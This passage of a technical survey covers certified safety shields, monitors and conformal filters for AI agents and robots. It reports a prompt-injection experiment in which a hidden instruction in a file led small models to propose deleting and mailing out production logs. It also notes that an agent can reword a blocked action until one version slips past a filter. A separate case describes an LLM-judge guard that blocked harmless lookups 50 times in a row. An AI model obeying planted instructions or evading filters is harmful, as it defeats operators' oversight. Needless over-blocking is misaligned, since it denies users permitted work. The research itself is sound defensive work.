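Here k is the number of possible results, R is the number of combinations with more than one possible result, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the R sets misses the true probabilities. With 3 possible results, 20 combinations and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 2,400, or about 7.78. This gives a β of about 0.062 with 4,000 samples and 0.39 with 100. Any probability added to one result has to come from the others, so a result's probability can exceed its estimate by at most β/2, which is 3.1 percentage points with 4,000 samples and 19.7 with 100.

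Suppose the file-handling agent can run an archiving script. The script normally brings the backup up to date, sometimes fails without changing anything, and could in principle destroy a record. Even if it destroyed nothing in 4,000 logged runs, the calculation allows for a 3.1% chance per call that it will. Over a task with ten calls, that risk rises to 27%, and reducing it to 5% would take about 149,000 logged runs. Ruling out a harm by counting therefore requires many runs. Adding possible results to the list has a much smaller effect, since going from three to ten raises β at 4,000 samples only from 0.062 to 0.080.

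If the logs never show an action in some state, the confidence set contains every probability distribution over the listed results. If any of those results is harmful, harm is certain in the worst case. If all of them are harmless and cannot lead to harm later, the filter can permit the action even though nobody has tried it.

### From probabilities to permitted actions

The next step computes the worst-case risk, ρ_k(s), which is the highest probability of failure within k steps from state s:

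ρ_k(s) = max over permitted actions a { max over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·ρ_{k−1}(s′) },

where C(s, a) is the confidence set and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk is 1 in a failure state and 0 once the agent has halted. With no steps left, it is 0 in every state that is not a failure.

This recursion resembles the one for the safety value function, but it assumes the agent does its best to cause a failure and the environment responds in the worst way consistent with the logs.

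The procedure starts from a shield that permits everything. It then forbids one action in one state at a time until the worst-case risk of the whole task is within the operator's risk budget ε. Each time, it chooses the action whose removal reduces risk the most relative to how often a competent agent would use it, and it keeps the goal reachable if possible. Without this weighting, the easiest way to make an agent safe would often be to keep it from leaving its starting point. HALT always stays permitted, so the procedure always ends within budget, though in the worst case the shield permits only HALT. Baheri and Wei don't claim that the resulting shield is the least restrictive possible.

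The same logs can be used both to choose the shield and to certify it, because the confidence sets are valid for all combinations at once with probability 1 − δ, whichever actions the shield later permits.

### What the certificate guarantees

The theorem has four assumptions. Three came up earlier: given the facts and the next action, the rest of the transcript is irrelevant (the Markov property); harm is permanent; and the agent can always stop safely before a failure. The fourth is that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. A website that serves different pages to different models would violate this assumption.

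Given these and complete lists of results, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, every agent that executes only permitted actions fails within the task's T steps with probability at most ρ_T(start). With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, there is at most a 5% chance that the logs were misleading, and if they were not, at most 10% of tasks end in harm.

The certificate covers any language model because the calculation assumes the worst possible one. The bound still holds if a company replaces its model or an attacker takes control of it, as long as the tools, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same.

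*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the situation to true-or-false facts and learns probabilities from logs, but it models how one particular agent behaves in its environment. It estimates the chance that the run will stay safe and intervenes when that chance drops too low. In household tasks, prompting the agent again at that point cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the baseline's task completion. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by up to 94% but reduced task completion more. Such a monitor can let a reliable agent continue in situations where a reckless one would do damage, but its estimates may no longer apply once the operator changes the model. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found no other study among those it covered that treats an agent's safety as a matter of probability.

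### Checking the certificate against the truth

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a problem where they could compute the true risk. An agent moves through a 7 × 7 grid whose central block is the failure set, and 16% of its moves slip. Without a shield, the worst possible agent almost always ends up in the block. They drew 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, built a new shield from each set with ε = 0.10, and calculated the exact risk from the worst agent the shield would allow.

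| Logged runs per set | Sets where the true risk stayed within certificate and budget | Average certified risk | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

More data shrinks the confidence sets, so the procedure forbids fewer actions and the true risk rises. The certificates are very cautious, at 9 to 38 times the true risk, partly because the method discards surplus samples. One shield built from 12,000 runs forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used every sample. The grid satisfies the four assumptions by design, so this experiment checks the statistics but does not test whether real agents satisfy those assumptions.

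The second environment is a small file system. The agent must get confirmation and then write to a protected production directory. It can cause harm if it gives itself write access to that directory before confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes files elsewhere and then sends data out. The 4,000 logged runs came from a competent scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each one against an adversarial agent.

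| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (treats the estimates as exact) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certified only for the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Count threshold (forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times) | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in shield fails because it treats anything not seen in the logs as impossible. The count threshold is too strict and forbids many harmless actions because the scripted agent did not need them. That agent finished 99% of its tasks with each of the five shields, so the difference between 4.2% and 80.2% would only affect an agent that works differently.

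In this test, the certified risk of zero probably comes mostly from the engineer's lists of possible results, rather than from counting samples. Even with 4,000 samples, any call that could do harm directly could still carry a risk of about 3%, so a bound that rounds to zero suggests that the shield blocked every listed route to harm.

### Language models behind the shield

Baheri and Wei then applied the same shield to language models without rebuilding it. They tested seven controllers in 150 runs each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. If a model proposed a forbidden call, the software blocked it and prompted the model again, and it halted the run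 after four blocked calls in a row.

Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of a controller's runs ended in harm. With it, none of the 1,050 did, although 150 runs per controller can't exclude a failure rate of one or two percent. The results at temperature 0 show how differently the models coped:

| Controller | Harm without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
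| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B model | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B model | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B model | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 7B model did harm only under attack. Without the shield, the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The shield stopped the attack by blocking the 39 deletions the model proposed, and it did not lower the model's success rate.

The 3B model became far more useful with the shield. It tended to give itself write access before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked this call and the software asked again, the model obtained the confirmation it had skipped. A filter that halted the agent at the first forbidden call would have ended those runs. Retrying did not help the 1.5B model, which opened every run with the forbidden call, never found another way, and never completed the task.

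The models were small ones from 2024, and the attack was a single fixed instruction. A stronger model or attacker would find more ways to misuse the permitted calls. The theorem covers them too, if the facts and the lists are right.

### Testing the choice of facts

The Markov property is the hardest of the four assumptions to be sure of, but the logs allow a partial test. For each state-action pair with enough data, Baheri and Wei group the results by the agent's previous state. If the facts are sufficient, the groups should differ only by chance.

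The test found no significant differences in any of the 160 combinations on the grid or the 15 in the file system. It can also expose a bad set of facts. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation, the test found differences in 4 of the 7 combinations it could check.

The test can't confirm that a description of the agent's state is good. Suppose the description of the agent with $100 includes only its account balance. The agent can get from $100 to $70 by signing the contract for three payments or by making a single harmless purchase. The balance then falls again after the contract but not after the purchase. Because the earlier balance was $100 in both cases, the test has nothing to compare and reports no problem. It would catch the difference if it also used the previous action. Baheri and Wei tried that version too, but it divided the data into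 such small groups that no combination on the grid had enough data to test.

A small dependence on history can also raise the bound on risk substantially. If the probabilities of the next state can differ by up to η between two histories with the same facts, the bound over T steps can rise by as much as T·η/2. Over ten steps, η = 0.01 could add five percentage points, which is the whole risk budget of the file system experiment. When Baheri and Wei shuffled that experiment's data at random, differences of up to about 0.20 appeared by chance, so the test could not have detected a dependence of 0.01. This problem may not affect the file system shield, because errors in the probabilities don't matter if no permitted action has a listed route to harm.

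An engineer who changes the facts after a failed test should certify the new facts on fresh logs. Otherwise, the engineer is checking the model against the same data used to revise it.

### A shield that also tells the agent what to do

The 1.5B model failed because the shield only showed which actions were forbidden. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that also suggests the next step. It is meant for work governed by a written manual, such as booking business travel. In the travel example, the agent must check the distance before any booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

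Language models translate the manual once, in advance. One model writes the rules in temporal logic, the formal language that RoboGuard uses, and adds conditions on the arguments of each call. Another writes sample runs and marks each one as allowed or forbidden by the manual. A program compares these verdicts with those of the formal rules and sends back any disagreements, and a third model resolves any that remain. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right, but it doesn't prove it.

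Software then turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results. In every position, it marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. This applies the idea of the safe set to rules instead of distances. The software also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty, such as making the booking the user asked for.

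Suppose a user wants to fly business class from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. If the agent first tries to book a train, MENTOR blocks the call and returns the rule with an instruction to check the distance. The distance is 700 km, so flights are allowed. When the agent tries to book business class, a solver searches for permitted arguments, and MENTOR suggests the same call with "economy". MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing without a booking. The only language model involved at this stage is a labeler, which turns the user's request and any free-text results into fixed labels such as "500 km or more".

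MENTOR can give the agent advice as text in the tool's output. With an open model, it can also change the probabilities of the next token, much as the filter for cheerful text does. It removes tokens that can lead only to forbidden calls and makes the tokens of helpful calls more likely.

### How well the guidance works

Anand and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent completed it in accordance with the manual in all five of five runs. These are the results on MANTRA, a benchmark by the same team, with advice delivered as text:

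| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

All eight figures rose, but each domain had about 50 tasks, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. On AgentOrca, a benchmark from other researchers, small open models gained much more. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks.

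The gain is mostly in consistency. The share of tasks that an agent solved in *at least one* of five runs fell in five of the eight comparisons above. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 mini in the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, from 95% to 86%, or about four tasks. Errors in the formal rules or the labels may have prevented the agent from solving some tasks that it could otherwise have solved occasionally.

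Much of MENTOR's lead over the three other guards seems to come from its guidance. The other guards often left the agent stuck. In one run, a guard that uses a language model as judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because the judge wrongly required the user to confirm each one. On average single-run success rate with open models, one of MENTOR's two versions beat all three guards in 14 of 16 comparisons. AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, won the other two, both with the strongest open model. MENTOR's own translation process had written AgentSpec's rules for this test.

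Checking arguments also matters. On a patient registration task from another benchmark, an unprotected Qwen3 model registered the patient with details that contradicted its own lookups in 68% of the runs counted as successes. With MENTOR's text advice, this fell to 0%.

The labeler is a weak point. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, two agents solved about 80% of the tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but only 2% to 9% when open models without special training did. The same agents did far better without a shield, solving 33% and 23% of these tasks in all five runs. A wrong label makes the shield enforce the wrong rule every time. In the retail domain, the choice of labeler made little difference, and a small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. The translation also needs a strong model. Qwen3's result in the operations domain fell from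 64% to 34% when Claude Sonnet wrote the rules instead of Claude Opus 5.

MENTOR can't guarantee that the agent finishes, and on MANTRA it no longer blocks the agent from quitting after the first 25 calls. It checks only tool calls, so it can't prevent the agent from telling a customer something false.

### What changes once some risk is allowed

MENTOR allows no rule violations and treats every result as possible, however unlikely. When the harm is a set of states to avoid, shields this strict have a well-known guarantee that they can prevent every failure without ever interfering with an agent that would have been safe anyway. But if every available action carries some risk, a strict shield permits none of them. Baheri and Wei's risk budget is one way around this.

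*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield that allows some risk cannot, in general, both keep every agent within the risk limit and avoid interfering with agents that are already within it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of states, actions and probabilities like the one above.) Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in one of two situations, each with a harmless action and an action that certainly leads to failure, and the operator accepts failure in half of all runs. An agent that takes the fatal action only after heads stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only after tails, but an agent that takes it after either result always fails. The shield can use the result of the toss, but not what the agent would have done after the other result. If it permits the fatal action in both situations, it fails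 to stop the third agent, and if it blocks the action in either situation, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. Baheri and Wei's shield can interfere with such agents because it has to keep even the worst agent within the limit.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by asking the agent for more information. Their shield tracks how much risk the agent is still allowed, and with each action the agent declares how it will divide that allowance among the states that could follow. Before the coin toss, it could assign everything to heads and nothing to tails. The paper proves that every agent that respects the shield is safe, and that an agent that makes suitable declarations can follow any safe policy. This holds for the worst case within a confidence set, as in Baheri and Wei's method. For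 a language model, other software would probably have to make the declarations.

The method uses a simulator to sample every action in every state, which logs from normal use can't provide. With few samples, the confidence sets were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the safety requirement. Shields that treated the estimates as exact were always available, but they often missed the requirement when data was limited. The plug-in shield in the file system failed for the same reason.

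Many probabilistic shields are simpler and only check whether the agent could still stay safe after the proposed action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes such a shield from a fixed dataset, again with confidence sets and a known list of possible results. On four small benchmarks, the shield made the learned policies better and safer, especially when data was scarce. In a Pacman maze, the worst 1% of training runs with the shield produced better policies than the average run without it.

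But this kind of shield doesn't account for the risks an agent has already taken. With a limit of 5%, it would let an agent take a 4% risk ten times in a row if a safe continuation existed each time, and the total risk would be 34%. Galesloot and colleagues state that they leave out past risk to keep the computation manageable. Their guarantee therefore applies to each action separately, whereas Baheri and Wei's covers the whole task. The percentages in two certificates are directly comparable only if both refer to single actions or both refer to whole tasks.

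All of these shields become less restrictive with more data, but a shield also affects which data the agent collects. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that improve while the agent learns. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the interval never shrinks. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits the action, which yields data but may cause harm. For an agent that works on real files or accounts, a test copy of the system is a better place to gather those data, as long as the copy responds as the original does.

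## When the learned model is wrong

A shield built from logs uses confidence sets to account for sampling error. A neural world model has no such bound, so the builder has to look for its errors. If a filter based on such a model misses a failure, the latent state may lack a relevant fact, the model may have predicted the wrong next state, or the failure classifier may have misjudged a state that the model represented and predicted correctly.

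Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observations, memory, dynamics and evaluation can all lead to unsafe decisions. Recorded runs with known outcomes help to separate these errors. The builder can run the failure classifier on latent states computed from real observations and on the states the world model predicted for the same moments, then compare both sets of results with what happened.

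| Result on recorded runs | Likely error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Right on observed states, wrong on predicted ones | Wrong dynamics, or a fact that shows only after the failure | More data, or more caution where predictions are unreliable |
| Wrong on observed states, but a newly trained classifier gets them right | Failure classifier | New threshold or new training |
| Wrong on observed states, and no new classifier gets them right | Missing information | Another sensor or check, or a different encoder |

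### When the latent state lacks a fact

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, but a colour camera shows only whether the wax has visibly melted. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but in only 3 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

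In one simulation, a car overheated if it stayed in a hot region, but the colour images showed the damage only after the car had left. The filter trained on those images learned to keep the car in the hot region, where it overheated without any visible damage.

Ordinary accuracy overstated how well the colour camera distinguished safe states from unsafe ones. A simple classifier on the encoded wax images was right 87% of the time with colour and 97% with infrared. When safe and unsafe states counted equally, it scored 63% with colour and 98% with infrared, and guessing would score 50%. Kim and colleagues also estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label and infrared images remove 80%.

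Their remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it acted earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but could not detect when lifting was necessary.

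Sometimes the missing fact becomes visible only after the failure. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle contained any. The colour-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues then changed the threshold at which the filter intervenes, without changing either model.

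### Conformal calibration in steps

They set the threshold by conformal calibration, the method that AnySafe and DreamGuard also use:

1. Fix the world model and the classifier, so that neither changes afterwards.
2. Collect failures that played no part in training. Here these were 50 runs in which the robot spilled rice.
3. For each run, note the highest spill probability that the model predicted for the movement that caused the spill.
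4. Choose the share of failures that the filter may miss, here 12%.
5. Multiply this share by the number of runs plus one and round down. Here 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, which gives 6.
6. Sort the 50 probabilities and take the sixth smallest as the threshold. The filter accepts a movement only if its predicted spill probability is below this number.

If a new spill comes from the same source as the other 50, its predicted probability is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the sorted list. The spill passes the filter only if its probability is among the lowest six, so the chance of a miss is at most 6/51, or about 11.8%.

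The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With either filter, the robot spilled in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target rate. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 30 of 50 trials and the colour-only filter in 9. Calibration thus works even for a poor model, but the filter then blocks many harmless actions.

The 11.8% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With only 50 runs, the true miss rate of a particular threshold typically lies within 4 or 5 percentage points of that average. The bound also applies to a single harmful action, so the risk grows when a language-model agent proposes another action after each refusal, especially if it rewords the same action until one version passes.

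The guarantee needs exchangeability, which means roughly that the new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and that their order doesn't matter. A new camera or a new kind of attack can break this condition. The filter can also break it, because its interventions change which situations come up. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the safety margins changes the controllers' behaviour, which can invalidate the guarantee the margins were based on.

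### Two situations with one latent state

No threshold can separate a safe situation from a dangerous one if both have the same latent state. Suppose the filter for the file-handling agent does not represent whether a record has an up-to-date backup. The logs contain 100 harmless calls, 40 of which deleted a record that had one, and 5 harmful calls, all of which deleted a record that did not. The filter receives the same input for all 45 deletions, so even a better classifier would have to either permit them all, losing five records, or block them all, including the 40 harmless ones.

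*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this as overlap, the share of harmless actions that the representation groups with at least one harmful action. In this example, overlap is 40%. Because neural latent states hardly ever repeat exactly, the paper groups similar states into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell.

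They prove by counting that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least the overlap if it accepts none of the recorded hazards. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with all the harmless actions in it.

One study compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block sits at a random place. A safety filter receives camera images and the ball's position and speed, and it brakes the ball when it refuses an action. The first design trains a classifier on the latent state of an unchanged world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone, and only the planner uses the world model. Conformal calibration set each filter to miss 2% of hazards.

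| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model's latent state | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder cut this to 7%. The other two filters had fewer collisions (4% and 1%), but they often left the ball stuck until time ran out.

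All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. For the classifier on the world model's latent state, this average hid a 15.3% miss rate for hazards caused by the block. Rahman and colleagues found the same problem with rare but dangerous arguments in tool calls. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The classifier on the world model's latent state told none of the pairs apart, while the filter with the separate encoder got 86% right. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had discarded it. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but not information missing from the observations.

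The overlap depends on how finely the cells divide the data. With 200 clusters, it falls to 84–86% for the first design and 37% for the separate encoder, though their ranking stays the same. The experiment also covers only one task and one world model. Even a classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one on the separate encoder, so missing facts were not the only reason for refusals. Some representations are evidently easier to learn from than others, even when nothing is missing.

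### Caution in unfamiliar situations

A world model can represent the present correctly and still predict the wrong future. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. In their training data, a simulated car never entered one dangerous region. When the world model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. A value function trained on such predictions learns that the region is harmless.

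The UNISafe filter uses several networks, each trained from a different random start to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce. UNISafe measures this disagreement, u, as the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every network gives a coin toss 50/50 odds, u is zero because the predictions match, even though the outcome is random.

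A transition counts as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. The margin becomes

min{ l(z), κ·(ε − u) },

where l is the failure classifier's margin and κ is a positive constant. Because the value function trains on this margin, the fallback policy avoids unfamiliar situations in advance instead of merely raising an alarm when it is in one.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε from familiar runs, so, as in DreamGuard, it limits false alarms rather than missed dangers. In one car simulation, raising ε by 0.3 above its calibrated value reduced balanced accuracy from 94% to 71%.

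Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Not completed | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

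UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe but intervened five times as often. The measure of disagreement leaves out randomness because including it prevented few further failures and left many more tasks unfinished (last row).

### Caution after a wrong prediction

Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a simulated car in an added slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The images still looked familiar, so UNISafe's networks kept agreeing and the car crashed. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether successive safety values are consistent, and it also failed because values learned from a wrong model can be consistent but wrong.

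Cao and Bansal instead measure the last prediction's error after each step, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation. The filter then finds the lowest safety value within a radius q of its next prediction and intervenes based on that value. If recent predictions were accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost like LatentSafe.

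A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It adjusts a level a after every step:

a(next) = a + λ·(α − miss),

where α is the target share of misses, λ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The radius is the (1 − a) quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so a miss lowers a by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. If a starts at 0.20, three misses in a row bring it down to 0.08, and the radius grows from the 80th to the 92nd percentile of past errors. The changes balance out when one step in five is a miss.

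Cao and Bansal tested the method in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the method had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the other filters. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, the method had the highest success rate. UNISafe failed less often under these changes but left many more tasks unfinished, because it treated unfamiliar states as failures and the arm stalled.

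They then replayed recorded attempts in which a real robot threw a tomato from a dustpan and missed the bin. With delayed images, their method prevented twice as many of these failures as the next best filter. The method took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for LatentSafe.

Its theorem is weak. With the simulation's settings, it guarantees with 95% probability that the prediction error stays within the radius in at least 53 of 100 steps. The guarantee covers errors in the latent state, not failures, and assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that filtering can break this assumption if the calibration data contains no recovery actions.

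The method also becomes more cautious only after an observed error. This may be enough for a car that has started to slide, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file may give no earlier sign that its model is wrong. UNISafe's advance warning is more useful for such actions, provided the networks disagree. Neither signal reveals a fact that the encoder leaves out. For example, a model of the wax could predict every colour image correctly while the pan overheated.

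### When the failure classifier is wrong

Sometimes a classifier ranks states correctly but has the threshold between safe and unsafe in the wrong place. Changing the threshold can correct this. In AnySafe's car simulation, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the same trained filter with three sets of labels, which counted positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of the forbidden one as failures. The car's closest distance to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. On the real robot, calibrating the filter to miss 1% of labelled failures instead of 10% made it intervene earlier.

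Adjusting the threshold cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the classifier gives a failure a safety score of 0.7 and a harmless state 0.4, any threshold high enough to reject the failure also rejects the harmless state. The builder then has to get better labels and retrain the classifier, along with any value function that learned from its scores.

### Remedies tried on language-model agents

Conformal calibration is the remedy that researchers have tried most on language-model agents. Rahman and colleagues use it to set a threshold for each kind of argument in a tool call. They choose the loosest threshold that satisfies

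(violations allowed in the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ risk budget,

where n is the number of calibration examples. Even with no violations, a budget of 1% needs at least 99 examples. They had between 145 and 531 examples of recipients and similar fields for each language model, but at most 22 of credentials such as passwords. They therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, and the guarantee covers only the group as a whole.

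On recorded runs, the method reduced successful attacks from 39.7% to zero. Task success fell from 35.1% to 25.2% when the software replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, and to 9.9% when it rejected the whole call. These figures don't include what a live agent would have done next.

They also tested attacks whose text no longer appeared word for word in the tool call. The filter was meant to let an attacker's value through in at most 2% of all recipients and similar fields. With a fixed threshold set on the old attacks, it let one through in 4.8% of them on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the average down to 0.04%, but the filter then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

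Language models can break the resemblance condition in other ways. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), sets of answers calibrated to include the correct one 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which guarantees still hold when a model's settings differ from those used in calibration. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, passes doubtful forecasts to a person, but it can miss a large shift in a machine that is only halfway through its life.

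The adaptive method that Cao and Bansal use has been applied to agents at least once, though to limit costs rather than harm. In *Green SARC* (2026), a cost limit calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of long ones instead of the intended 90%, and adaptive updates brought coverage down to 90.0%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method that controls the long-run average risk without assuming that new cases resemble old ones, although an average is less useful when a single failure is irreversible.

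For wrong predictions, the best evidence on agents comes from Zhao and colleagues. They had seven language models forecast risks in recorded runs. Some were accurate overall but missed many of the risky steps, because most steps were safe. Several also caught far fewer risks when they had to look beyond the next action. In another experiment, the researchers tampered with the forecasts that a filter used to check an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B:

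| What the filter used | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in the forecast | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety score was highest when the forecasts were inverted, probably because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. A better safety score therefore doesn't prove that a filter's predictions are right. Testing each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, was no safer than forecasting its result, so errors in predicting the next step were probably not the main problem here.

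The other remedies seem to have been tried only on robots or in simulation: the extra sensor during training, the separate safety encoder, UNISafe's disagreement measure, Cao and Bansal's error feedback, and AnySafe's calibration to a user's pictures. The overlap measure would be easy to apply to agents that use tools. Baheri and Wei's method already treats each combination of facts and tool type as a cell, so a builder could count how many harmless calls in the logs share a cell with a harmful one.

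## Harms and situations the filter does not cover

Even a filter whose predictions are all correct can prevent only the harms its rules describe, and only by acting on the calls it gets to check. Shawn Ray works out the limits of such filters in *What Can Be Enforced?*, with the example of an assistant that sends email and moves money for a user under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
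- It never transfers more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

Ray asks which rules a filter can enforce without error, how many harmless actions it has to block if it relies on a fallible judge, and what happens once blocking changes the agent's later proposals. Only the first question applies to the transfer limit. The rule on personal data needs a judge, usually a language model, because no simple check recognises all personal data. If the filter blocks an email, the agent may write a different one that does not appear in any record of unfiltered runs.

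### Rules a filter can enforce exactly

For the transfer limit, the filter keeps one counter per recipient and day. It permits a transfer of v dollars if s + v ≤ c, where s is the total already sent and c is the limit. With a limit of $500 and $420 already sent, it permits a transfer of $80 and blocks one of $100. The revocation check needs only one yes-or-no fact. Both checks are exact as long as the filter reads the recipient and amount correctly and takes the date from a trusted clock.

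Exact enforcement means the filter prevents every violation and never intervenes in a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation happens at a definite step and the filter's memory is enough to recognise that step. In the model, the memory consists of a finite number of internal states, a few stored values and the counters.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. No step definitely breaks the rule, because the confirmation could still arrive later. But the filter must permit or block the payment now. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come, and if it permits the payment, it cannot reverse it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can suppress actions and insert others. Such a monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation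 arrives, but only if the payment can wait.

A very expressive rule language also makes rules harder to check. Rules with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero can simulate any computer program. Ray uses this to show that no software can determine, for every set of such rules, whether they would ever block anything. The check becomes possible if counters only go up and the rules compare each one only with fixed numbers, because a counter's exact value no longer matters once it has passed the largest of those numbers. Spending caps, quotas and revocation all fit within this restriction.

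### What blocking cannot achieve

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) established the classical version of these limits for monitors that watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. For example, once a customer has paid, such a monitor can block everything the seller's software might do except deliver the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery because the software can stop.

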